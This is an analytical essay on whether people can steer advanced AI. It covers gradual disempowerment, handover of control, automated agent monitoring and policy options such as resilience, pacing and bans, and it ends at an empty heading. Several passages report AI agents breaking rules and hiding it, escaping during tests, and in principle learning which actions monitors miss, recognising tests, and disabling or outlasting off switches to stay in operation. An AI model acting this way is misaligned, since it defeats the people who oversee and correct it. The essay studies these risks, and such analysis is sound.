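According to EconoTimes, Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research for many years, cites weaknesses in self-driving and robotics as evidence that AI remains well short of general intelligence. Some recent evidence about office work is consistent with his view. In November, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own staff's work. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that score best on its index. None met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

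LeCun's examples apply more to MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument than to Wang's warning about AI research. Weak robots would delay any science that depends on physical experiments. AI research takes place almost entirely on computers, so a system that can't clear a table may still be able to write a training program, run it and study the results. For such research, Epoch AI's test is the more relevant objection, because it suggests that people still do enough of the tasks, at human speed, to limit the overall pace. The tasks left to people are also becoming fewer, so LeCun's doubts are a better reason to expect a delay than to expect safety.

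### How fast governments can move

Governments have acted quickly in emergencies. In 2008 Congress authorised $700 billion to rescue the financial system 18 days after the bank Lehman Brothers failed. In March 2020 it passed a package of about $2 trillion within two weeks of the president declaring an emergency over Covid. Britain authorised a Covid vaccine in December 2020, less than 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, although vaccines had usually taken many years. Democracies can therefore pass laws in much less than five years in an emergency.

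These responses had advantages that a response to AI might lack. Each followed a disaster that everyone could see. Governments were mostly paying people or approving a product, which few powerful companies oppose. The vaccine makers also used decades of earlier research. Even a fast response to visible damage does little good if the damage is permanent.

Regulators can sometimes move quickly, without waiting for a disaster, if they already have the power to act. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from Italy. OpenAI restored it about four weeks later, after changing its privacy notices and controls. Italy didn't need a new law, because the European Union's privacy rules had applied since 2018. But the authority could act only on privacy and related matters,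 not on other dangers it might have seen in the product.

AI could also speed up governments, and MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend using it to improve their decisions. It can already draft rules, summarise thousands of public comments and search company records for signs of trouble. But as in AI research, the slowest task limits the overall speed. Suppose a law takes five years: two for officials to analyse and draft it, and three for politicians to negotiate it. If AI did the analysis and drafting instantly, the law would still take three years. In that time, a quantity that doubles every nine months would grow 16-fold, compared with about 100-fold over five years. That is a large improvement, but politicians can't delegate the negotiation to AI without giving up its purpose. Amodei cites the time public deliberation takes as one reason to slow AI down.

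Supervision is easier to automate than consent, and AI companies have already automated much of it. IT之家 reports that one Anthropic system checks AI agents' actions before they happen. In August it checked more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 records a week for further examination, of which about 50 reach a person. No human team could read all the flagged records, so the alternative to AI supervision at this scale is to run far fewer agents.

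AI companies intend to run more agents. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, reports that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. She expects that people at the leading companies will be left only to read AI-written reports and check that the agents are still doing what they should. They could respond quickly, but only to problems that the AI systems had noticed and reported accurately.

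## Whether people can lose control without anyone taking it

People who supervise AI by reading AI-written reports have given up some control, though nobody took it from them. The runaway argument's fourth premise is that people and organisations will pass more decisions to AI until taking them back becomes impractical or impossible. The steering argument's fifth premise is that people will keep enough authority and understanding to use the controls they have.

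The best-known case for the runaway premise is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and four other researchers. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence through many separate decisions to rely on AI, without anyone seizing power. Kulveit and his colleagues think this could happen even if every AI system did what its owner wanted, and that the loss could be permanent.

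### Why institutions have needed people

People influence institutions openly when they vote or choose what to buy, and also because most institutions would stop working without them. *Position* (2025), the paper's conference version, warns that AI can weaken both kinds of influence.

A company needs workers and customers, so even unkind owners have to pay wages and make things that people want. Even unkind rulers need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who may strike, desert or rebel if they are treated badly enough. A culture needs people too, because stories and customs survive only if someone repeats them, and customs that ruin their followers tend to die out.

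The argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people's labour, taxes, military service and attention.
2. AI can supply more and more of what these systems need, often better or more cheaply.
3. Companies and governments that keep people in these roles fall behind those that replace them, so leaders feel pressure to replace people even if they would rather not.
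4. Institutions that need people less have less reason to adapt to them.
5. A loss of influence in one area causes losses in others. Companies made rich by AI can pay for lobbying and media, for example, and the resulting laws and opinions favour still more reliance on AI.
6. People could therefore lose their influence over society for good, although nobody planned it.

The fifth step makes this more than a prediction of unemployment. Workers who lose their jobs in a democracy can normally vote for higher benefits, and voters who lose an election can still strike or boycott. If all these forms of influence weaken together, people can't use one to restore another.

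### A state that lives on AI taxes

In 2024 the US federal government raised more than 80% of its revenue from individual income tax and payroll taxes, which people pay mostly on their wages. It raised only about a tenth from taxes on company profits. Suppose a country with a similar balance collects 80 units of tax a year from people and 20 from AI firms. After AI has taken over most work, it collects 10 from people and 90 from AI firms.

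The finance ministry can spend 10 on either adult education, which would raise tax revenue from people by 15%, or power stations for data centres, which would raise tax revenue from AI firms by 15%. The table shows the ministry's net gain or loss from each option.

| Where the taxes come from | Adult education | Power stations |
|---|---|---|
| People 80, AI firms 20 | +2 | −7 |
| People 10, AI firms 90 | −8.5 | +3.5 |

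A minister who cared only about the budget would spend on education while people paid most of the taxes, and on power stations once AI firms paid most of them. Ministers also want to be re-elected, so they might fund education anyway. But voters now have less bargaining power. A general strike could once have cost the government up to 80 a year, and now it could cost at most 10. An AI firm that pays a third of the industry's taxes could cost the government 30 by moving its data centres abroad.

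Suppose voters then demand a higher tax on AI firms. The firms pay for a campaign against it, and many voters get their news from AI assistants that the same firms run. The government hesitates, and protests begin. In the past, rulers in this position had to worry about whether their forces would obey. The Russian monarchy fell in 1917 after soldiers in Petrograd were ordered to fire on crowds and mutinied instead. A government with automated police would not have that worry. Kulveit and his colleagues expect AI to make revolutions much easier to contain.

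This scenario doesn't require anyone to be wicked or any AI system to disobey. The government could stop the process early by taxing the firms before it depended on them, or by giving every citizen shares in them. Nationalising the firms would help less, because although ministers would no longer fear the firms leaving, they would need their citizens even less than before.

### Does influence depend on being useful?

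Pensioners seem to refute the argument. They do little paid work and cost governments a great deal. American retirees receive well over $1 trillion a year from Social Security, the state pension. Yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut pensioners' benefits, because pensioners vote and their votes count as much as anyone else's.

But pensioners live among people whose work is still needed. Workers support pensions because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. The officials and soldiers who would have to enforce an unjust law also expect to grow old. If AI did nearly all the work, everyone would be in a pensioner's position, with no majority of needed workers to protect them. Pensioners are therefore good evidence that a group can keep its influence after it stops working, but weaker evidence that a whole population can.

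Being useful does not guarantee influence either. Enslaved people grew most of the cotton that British mills used in the 1850s, and they had no political rights. People gain power from their work mainly when they are free to refuse it. This suggests that usefulness, which Kulveit and his colleagues describe, is one of several supports for human influence, alongside law, organisation and moral belief.

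States that depend on oil or mineral revenue are a closer comparison, because their governments can raise money without taxing many people. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that relied heavily on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But a 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, which followed individual countries over much longer periods, found no general tendency for resource wealth to make a country more authoritarian.

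Both findings are compatible with the idea that it matters whether the institutions or the money came first. Norway had been a democracy for generations when drillers found a large oilfield in its waters in 1969, and it remains one. Kuwait was already a monarchy when it became rich. It later gained an elected parliament that could obstruct ministers, but the emir suspended it in 2024. Like Norway, today's democracies would already have old institutions when wealth from AI arrived.

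Yet even Norway has always needed its people. Its oil fund pays for roughly a quarter of government spending, taxes on the rest of the economy pay for most of what remains, and Norwegians still staff the ministries and the army. One reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong wanted more concrete scenarios and more evidence like the paper's discussion of resource-rich states. That criticism is fair, but the best evidence would come from a country whose economy, civil service and police force could all run without its citizens, and no such country has existed yet.

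### Would a few people stay in charge?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online reply to the paper, accepts that AI could concentrate power in a small number of business owners, executives and officials, but sees little reason to think that these people would lose power too. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and perhaps dozens of people control them. If their AI systems are aligned, meaning that they reliably do what those in charge want, it is unclear why these people would compete so hard that they all ended up powerless.

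Dozens of people can reach an agreement more easily than millions can, and an aligned AI adviser could warn them where their competition was leading. This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control. It would be weaker if those in charge were approving the AI's plans without being able to understand them any longer.

The objection is also little comfort to everyone else, for whom AI would still be a runaway process. But a small ruling group might share its wealth or later restore elections, whereas if nobody had control, no one could decide to do either.

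### Would people fight back?

The citizens in the example did little until it was too late. Jedlička thinks this passivity is the main weakness of gradual scenarios. His August 2026 critique covers Kulveit and his colleagues, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. She expects manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations to weaken institutions bit by bit until society collapses.

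Jedlička argues that people act on what they believe about events, often before those events happen. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Fear of AI could likewise change politics long before AI disempowers anyone. He calls this a "social singularity", a break in social life that happens because people expect superintelligence and that is strong enough to redirect AI's development. People who expect AI to take over could then act in ways that prevent it.

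He gives several reasons to expect resistance. New machinery has provoked organised revolts before, including the Luddite revolts and the Swing Riots, in which English farm workers destroyed threshing machines from 1830. AI threatens many highly skilled workers, who may be better at organising than textile workers were. People also tend to resist when they feel someone is taking away a freedom they value. Countries will adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so he doubts the whole world would slide into disempowerment together.

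The historical cases are mixed. The Luddites lost, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged the farm workers' revolt the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century, because threshing machines did not return on the old scale. Jedlička's modern examples include the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which lasted almost five months and won limits on how studios could use AI. The writers succeeded because studios still needed their scripts. Their victory is evidence that people will resist and that resistance works best while employers depend on the people resisting. If Kulveit and his colleagues are right that this dependence is shrinking, a similar strike might fail in ten years.

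Some people would oppose those who resist AI. Jedlička expects AI to create a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs or investments depend on it, opposed by "anti-AI radicals". Others could become loyalists out of affection. He describes a 2026 study in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. Voters who had grown up with such companions might not want a government to switch them off.

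People may also fail to notice that they are losing influence while their living standards rise, whereas a Luddite could see the machine that had replaced him. The government in the example could afford generous benefits for years, and a citizen whose income rises every year has little reason to protest about where tax revenue comes from.

Jedlička makes a smooth, unopposed decline look less likely, but he does not show that people would keep control. He acknowledges that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades, that societies which escaped disaster in the past may not escape it again, and that people could still lose control permanently. His critique adds to the steering argument the possibility that the public will react early enough to change something. The votes against data centres in November 2026 are a small sign that it might.

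### Has anyone ever been in control?

People can lose control only if they once had it, and the economist Robin Hanson doubts that they did. People took up farming, and later industry, through local choices made for local reasons, and the ways of life that produced more food, wealth or soldiers spread. No group chose either one for humanity as a whole. Human values changed as well, mostly without anyone reflecting on whether they should. Hanson therefore expects our descendants to have values that we would find strange, whether or not they build advanced AI.

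Hanson also thinks people can do little to control a technology before they have seen it. He points out in *Foom update* (2022) that someone in the year 1000 could not have thought usefully about how to control cars or international courts, because control depends on details that nobody knew. People have usually waited for concrete examples before working out how to control something. Waiting makes sense for distant technologies, but the argument no longer supports waiting on AI, because developers now have plenty of examples to study. The argument also assumes that the first examples leave people able to learn from them.

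Hanson's history is largely right about farming, which spread over thousands of years among people who could not have known where it would lead. It is less accurate about the past two centuries. Nobody chose the overall direction of change in that period, but governments deliberately altered parts of it when they removed lead from petrol and nearly ended CFC production.

It is also unclear what follows from a long history without control. *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, an online reply to Hanson, objects that earlier people would not have endorsed how values drifted after their deaths. Past drift is no reason for people now to accept more of it, let alone to accept being killed by AI.

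Hanson's view may even strengthen the case for worrying about gradual disempowerment. If nobody steered the great transitions of the past, something else must have kept their results tolerable for most people most of the time. It may have been the need for human workers, parents and soldiers, because a society that let too many of them starve would have failed. Advanced AI could remove that need, and a society that had never been in control would then have no other protection.

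### Living with systems nobody fully controls

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi also think that people have long lived inside systems they don't control, but they draw a calmer conclusion. Their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute compares AI to markets, bureaucracies and democracy. They call all four social technologies, meaning systematic ways of organising relations between people. Each works by simplifying. A price reduces everything about how a loaf of bread was made to one number, and a census reduces millions of lives to a few categories. A language model similarly condenses a huge body of human writing into patterns that people can use.

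Every such summary leaves something out, and the omission can help some people and hurt others. Farrell and Shalizi give the example of grain trading in nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants sorted wheat into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The owners of the grain elevators, which stored farmers' wheat, learned to mix in just enough good wheat to lift a poor batch into a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how such a technical system was robbing them.

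The farmers eventually got Illinois to regulate the elevators, beginning in 1871, and the Supreme Court upheld the state's right to do so in 1877. Regulation changed how the grain market worked and who profited, though nobody gained control of the market as a whole. Farrell and Shalizi expect roughly the same with AI, with a long, confusing political struggle in which people partly govern a system they can't fully understand.

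Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI could replace government offices altogether. Officials constantly have to choose between goals such as speed and fairness, and no calculation can settle how much of one is worth how much of the other. AI may also give rulers less control than they hope. Chinese officials already manipulate the statistics their superiors use to judge them. If the superiors turn to AI-written reports, the officials can write documents designed to mislead the AI. Farrell and Shalizi tentatively bet that bureaucracies equipped with AI will be harder to control than enthusiasts hope or critics fear.

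Their point about conflicting goals is persuasive, and better models do not weaken it, because it concerns what people want rather than what machines can do. They also argue that language models do well on average but badly on rare or new cases. It is harder to accept this as a lasting limit now that models solve mathematical problems that no one had been able to solve. But it is still reasonable to worry about how a model would handle an unusual claim for benefits, because a computer can't check that decision as it can check a proof.

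A more basic problem with the comparison to markets and bureaucracies is that both consist of people at every level. A clerk can leak a document, bend a foolish rule or refuse an order, and a trader can stop trading. Illinois farmers could vote, and the grain elevators were useless without their wheat. Farrell and Shalizi show that people can partly govern systems they don't understand, but all their precedents are systems that could not run without people.

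### Handing over on purpose

Drift of this kind differs from a handover, in which people deliberately give AI systems authority over society's direction. Both could happen with perfectly obedient AI. Someone has to propose a handover, which gives others a chance to argue about it, attach conditions or vote it down, but drift happens without a proposal. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the paper by Kulveit and his colleagues, accepts that letting AI succeed humanity need not end in disaster, but warns that if people lose control unintentionally, "your chances look especially terrible".

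Piper describes a deliberate transfer of control that AI companies have already begun, although it covers AI research rather than society as a whole. She argued in September that the leading companies' stated plan is to have less human oversight of their next models, even after AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Automating AI research will take far more agents than people have time to watch, and as the work becomes too complex for people to follow, existing models will in effect make the key decisions about their successors.

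Much of Piper's evidence comes from the AI companies themselves. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power that AI used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that results become harder to interpret as systems become more capable. Piper concludes that these companies are mainly trying to automate their own jobs, and only secondarily everyone else's.

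Piper's title, which calls losing control "the plan", goes further than this evidence. The companies plan to check a smaller share of the work by hand, and hope to stay in control through automated monitoring. The head of any large organisation also relies on reports, but can compare the accounts of employees who have different interests and make different mistakes. An AI agent and the AI that monitors it may share the same blind spots, especially if they are versions of one model. Piper's claim that most people do not know about the plan is better supported, and she is convinced that they would try to stop it if they did. A company can deliberately hand over control without the public's consent.

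Almost every AI leader who has spoken about handing society over to AI opposes it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, also opposes it, but thinks strong forces would push people towards it even if superintelligence were aligned, because every known alternative looks worse in some way. He warns that rejecting a handover is not itself a plan for avoiding one.

Blame is one such force. Imagine a health minister whose AI adviser is right more often than her own staff. If patients die after she follows its advice, she can say that she relied on the best available system, but if they die after she overrules it, she may lose her job. After a few years, no minister overrules the AI. It then makes the decisions in practice, even though people publicly rejected a handover and the law still gives ministers the final word.

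In a post of 30 November, OpenAI proposes to avoid this by limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It concedes that even a perfectly aligned AI, if it were vastly beyond human understanding, "may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Making AI obedient would therefore not be enough, because people can't usefully direct a system if they can't judge what it offers them. A limit tied to human abilities addresses that problem, but it would do less about drift, since people can come to depend on a system that is only slightly better than they are.

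### When AI works against its instructions

AI systems that act against instructions pose a different danger from drift or handover. During 2026, AI agents sometimes broke rules and concealed what they had done, without being asked to. These incidents suggest that people may have to steer systems that react to attempts to control them.

When governments restricted lead in petrol, the companies that sold it changed their behaviour, though the lead itself did not. Mill owners also adapted to evade the Factory Acts. Governments therefore have long experience of opponents who adapt, but those opponents were people who needed sleep, feared prison and took years to train. An AI agent can work continuously, run as thousands of copies and use whatever it learns about its monitors.

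Past results are a poorer guide when an opponent adapts. Suppose a monitor stops 99% of harmful actions. If an agent causes harm only by accident, about ten in every thousand harmful actions will get through. If the agent is trying to cause harm and learns which kind of action the monitor misses, it can take only actions of that kind, and nearly all of them may get through. The 99% figure would then overstate the protection the monitor provides, even though the monitor has not become worse.

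Trials become less informative for the same reason. An engineer testing a bridge can assume that it will not perform better because she is watching. If an AI system can recognise a test, its good behaviour may mean that it is safe, or only that it detected the test. People normally learn more about a technology as they use it, which is the hopeful half of the Collingridge dilemma, but if the technology can mislead them, they may become more confident without learning anything.

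AI systems can also undermine the controls people use to steer them. Cars can't interfere with a speed limit, but an off switch for an AI system works only if the system can't disable it, copy itself elsewhere or persuade someone not to press it. People therefore have to keep updating the controls, because a rule that worked last year may fail this year if the system has changed its methods.

Drift would make such a contest much harder to win. A hospital that has replaced its doctors with an AI system may have to leave the system running even after managers discover that it has been deceiving them, because no doctors are left to take over. An AI system trying to stay in operation would not need to use force if society couldn't function without it.

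An AI might also act before people react to it. In a footnote, Jedlička suggests that a sufficiently advanced AI could predict social upheavals that human experts fail to foresee, and could perhaps trigger them or guide society towards them. This is speculative, but it limits how much anyone can infer from past revolts against machines, because a power loom could not try to divide the weavers who wanted to smash it.

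## How to act while the question is unsettled

Companies, governments and voters have to decide what to do about AI before anyone knows whether people can steer it. A common suggestion is to act as though people can, because effort matters only if they can. If they can't, they lose little by trying.

Suppose an attempt to steer AI has a 10% chance of success, success would be worth 100, and the attempt would take resources worth 5. The expected benefit is 10, so the expected net gain is 5. A low chance of success is therefore no reason to give up when this much is at stake.

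But an attempt to steer can also do harm. A country that halted its own careful developers might leave the lead to careless developers abroad. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the attempt backfires and does damage of 60. That subtracts another 6, so the expected result is −1. The attempt is worth making only if the chance of backfiring is below about 8%. The argument therefore works for actions that can hardly do much damage, such as making companies report accidents, but may fail for a sudden halt by one country, which could do a lot.

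The argument also leaves out how people can prepare in case steering fails, as a town builds shelters for a hurricane it can't steer. Suppose putting the same 5 into preparations would yield a benefit of 8 whether or not people can steer AI. The net gain would be 3, compared with 5 for a steering attempt that can't backfire and −1 for one that can.

The 10% isn't fixed either. It depends on how many other people try, and therefore on whether they believe that trying is worthwhile.

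### Does calling AI inevitable help to make it so?

Suppose 60 of 100 senators privately favour a limit on AI that needs 51 votes, but each would lose donors by supporting it. If they all believe that no limit can pass, none of them will give up donors to support one, and the limit will fail although most of them wanted it. A belief in inevitability can defeat a measure in this way if the only obstacle is a lack of support, but if foreign developers would ignore the limit, greater confidence among senators won't change that.

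Ben Rhodes, a former adviser to President Barack Obama, describes something similar among people with much more power than a single voter. In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?* (2026), he writes that AI companies say only the government can slow them down, while the government says the market will set the pace. Both add that they couldn't stop anyway because of the race with China. Even if each statement is sincere, together they leave nobody responsible.

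Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for such beliefs in six US Senate hearings on AI oversight, which a Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach classified the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped passages from the hearings into themes. The three recurring themes were that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that the American companies building it promote the country's values.

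William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal chaired a subcommittee hearing where two of the three witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcement. Leach concludes that a belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to dismiss laws that would slow AI or meaningfully shape it.

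Leach also finds a contradiction in the industry's testimony, which presented AI as unstoppable but also as so fragile that strict rules would stall it. A company could hold both views if it thought American rules would stall AI only in America. But then it would be predicting who will build AI, which is a weaker claim than saying nobody can stop it.

The hearings are good evidence that senators and executives talked about AI in similar ways, but weak evidence that the executives persuaded the senators. Booker mentioned the genie at the first hearing and Dally mentioned it at the third, so Booker didn't get the image from Dally's testimony. Blumenthal had doubts about a pause but still proposed strict rules. In September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley published a plan to require developers of the most advanced models to get a licence from an independent body. Congress did not adopt it.

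*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts from rival camps. One is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Another is a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to advance faster. The third is by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which wants technology to serve marginalised communities. The paper examines what future each text describes, who wins and loses in it, what part science plays, and how much choice people have.

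They found determinism in all three texts. MIRI expects catastrophe unless the world builds an "off switch" for AI development, Andreessen expects prosperity if governments leave markets alone, and DAIR expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities resist. But this uses the word too loosely. A doctor who says that an infection will kill a patient without antibiotics is not a fatalist. Bimber's strict definition of determinism requires that only one future be possible, whatever people want. None of these texts meets it, because each calls for action.

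Oldenburg and Papyshev are more convincing when they argue that each camp presents its own remedy as the only one, which makes other policies harder to see. They prefer to judge policies by their observable results and adjust them as evidence arrives. This approach would suit a rule about AI in hiring, but it would be less useful against a danger whose first observable result was irreversible.

Neither study can establish that talk of inevitability changed any law. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviewing the people involved. A senator might call AI unstoppable because a lobbyist said so, because he already thought so, because it excuses a decision he made for other reasons, or because the evidence supports it. The transcript would be the same in every case. Researchers would learn more from an experiment that asked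 a random half of a group of voters or legislative staff to read that AI is inevitable, then compared the two halves' support for a particular limit.

Events since the hearings suggest that any effect is not overwhelming. After years of hearing that nobody could stop AI, American voters rejected data centres in nearly every local ballot on them in November 2026, and members of Congress have proposed banning superintelligence.

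### When confidence leads to neglect

People who are too sure they are in control may do as little as people who think control is impossible. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the backup power supply of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Three years earlier, the plant's owner had calculated that a wave of about that height was possible, but had not strengthened the plant's defences in time. In its 2015 report, the International Atomic Energy Agency partly blamed a widespread assumption in Japan that its plants were so safe that such a disaster was "simply unthinkable".

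An AI company that trusts its monitoring software could make a similar mistake by running more agents than its staff could handle if the software failed. A government could make it by assuming it can always pass a law later.

The phrase "normal technology" might encourage such complacency, although Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call for heavy spending on defence. The law professor Paul Ohm, who reviewed their work for Jotwell in June 2026, likes the phrase because it puts the burden of proof on people who say that AI will be unlike any earlier technology. Although that is a reasonable rule for deciding what to believe, it is a poor one for planning, because it can make sense to prepare for a harm without proof that it will happen, as homeowners do when they buy fire insurance.

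Ohm also reports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that aggressive safety laws would be premature because, written today, they would address the wrong problems. They compare writing such laws now to preparing for electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution. This comparison, like Hanson's case for waiting, is weaker now that legislators can study escaped agents and automated research.

### Resilience

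In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan explain why they prefer resilience to what they call extraordinary intervention. They give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It restricts people because of harm that they might cause, before there is clear evidence of that harm.
- It puts the burden on people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
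- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order.

The more of the three an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan's example of overreach is a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have made it a crime to put any description of bomb-making on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

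The second mark fits misuse better than accidents. If a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital, the developer only supplied a tool. But if a developer's own agents escape and attack another company, the developer is directly responsible, and restricting the developer is not extraordinary.

Kapoor and Narayanan give two reasons why governments neglect resilience. First, resilience requires many institutions to work together. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to share warnings, and thousands of hospitals and schools have to repair their systems. A president can restrict a few companies without any of this. Second, restrictions are "morally satisfying", because the companies that create the risk bear most of the burden.

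Resilience depends on society surviving the first serious harm and learning from it. If an AI system does permanent damage or adapts faster than its opponents, better-defended hospitals won't be enough. Ohm separately objects that Kapoor and Narayanan rely too much on resilience and do too little about the concentration of power in a few technology companies. A town could be well protected against cyberattacks and still have no influence over what those companies build.

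Kapoor and Narayanan reply that relying on restriction is also dangerous. They argue that if training ever becomes cheap enough for people to get around the restrictions, the damage will be greater because nobody will have prepared.

This is a good argument against relying on restriction alone, but mild restrictions can make resilience work better. Suppose hospitals need 12 months to repair the flaws a new model can find, and criminals can get an equally capable model four months after the developer finishes training. If hospitals start repairs when the developer finishes, they are exposed for eight months. If a rule delays criminals' access by another four months, the exposure falls to four months. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could help in this way, and rank voluntary testing low on their scale of extraordinary measures.

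### Restriction and pacing

Amodei supports both pacing and restriction, in which a government can stop particular models. The New Republic, which is sceptical of his motives, quotes his suggestion that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of models it considers too risky.

The power to control deployment would do nothing about agents that escape during a developer's own tests. Pacing addresses more of that danger, because a company that has to wait before using a new model for research has time to examine it first.

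These policies assume that officials can tell which models are dangerous and that rivals will face similar limits. If officials are wrong about the danger, patients wait longer for useful drugs and small companies may never catch up. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares safety rules written by leading AI companies to generic-drug approval rules written by brand-name drugmakers to keep generics off the market. If rivals don't face similar limits, the country that slows down loses some of its lead.

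Both losses are real, but a government can limit them. If a 60-day wait has achieved nothing after a year, the government can shorten it. It is harder to recover a lost lead over a rival.

### A ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill they introduced in September 2026, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

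Nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence. Development of other advanced AI would stop until a new federal department had written rules for it, and companies would then need the department's approval before releasing a model to the public. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere.

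The bill would also ban systems with any of six "precursor" traits. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and that he was excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs.

Critics object to the definitions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a libertarian opinion article, points out that one of the defining traits is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors' own press release said that today's models can already automate such research, so by their account the bill would outlaw products that companies now sell. It would punish recklessness as well as deliberate violations. Someone who thinks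 today's models are too dangerous might welcome a ban on them, but a legislator who voted only to prevent a future superintelligence might be surprised by it.

Gary Marcus wants an AI agency and might support a temporary pause, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he opposes the bill, calling a permanent, one-sided ban on research into superhuman AI "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". He also thinks authoritarian states could exploit the difficulty of measuring what AI can do. He prefers a standard suggested by Anthony Aguirre, under which developers could build more capable systems once they had shown an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control them. This gives companies a reason to invest in safety, whereas under a permanent ban a company that learned to control such systems would still need a new Act of Congress to build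 them. The standard's weakness is that an authority under pressure might accept poor evidence.

Casar has since suggested a narrower bill that would ban only recursive self-improvement. *Reason* reports that he called this a "really important priority" for the new Congress and thought some Republicans might support it. Representative Ro Khanna planned something similar. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, describes Khanna's proposal to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist.

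A narrow ban addresses the concern about speed in the runaway argument, and requires giving up much less than a ban on all advanced AI would. But it is hard to define. If it covered only research that AI does with no human supervision, it would stop nothing that Anthropic has reported doing. If it covered any AI that greatly accelerates research, it might forbid ordinary coding tools. With either definition, checking compliance would be as hard as it is for a waiting period.

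A ban assumes that nobody can make superintelligence safe soon and that governments can stop everyone from building it. If developers could make it safe, people would lose whatever cures and wealth it might have brought. If governments can't stop everyone, the ban restrains only the developers who obey it. A narrow ban also assumes that self-improvement is the main danger, so it would not stop criminals from misusing existing models or institutions from slowly coming to depend on AI.

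The full bill is unlikely to pass soon. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that it had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but President Trump could still veto the bill.

| Policy | If people can steer AI | If they cannot |
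|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Reduces harm while governments work out better rules, but leaves AI's direction to its developers | Still reduces any harm that society can survive |
| Restriction and pacing | Gives people time to test models and repair weak systems | Slows the developers who comply, and may put others in front |
| Ban | Prevents the worst outcomes, at the price of any benefits from safe superintelligence | Stops careful developers and leaves the field to the rest |

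### Steps that make sense on either view

A step is worth taking under both views if it is easy to undo and helps even when steering fails. Kapoor and Narayanan name three measures that both sides of their debate accept: transparency, audits, and legal protection for outside researchers who test AI for dangers. They complain that the federal government has yet to take concrete action on any of them. Better security for hospitals and power grids and screening of synthetic DNA orders also qualify, because both reduce harm from people who don't use AI.

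Funding research on how to verify an AI agreement between rival countries is a less obvious option. If the countries never agree, much of the money will be wasted. But they can't make a reliable agreement without a way to check compliance, and developing one could take years. The wasted money would be a small loss compared with discovering in an emergency that both countries are willing to stop but neither can check on the other.

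Even these steps can fail. An audit that misses a serious problem may be worse than no audit if it leads a company or government to take a larger risk, so it matters a lot who chooses and pays the auditors.

### Who may steer?

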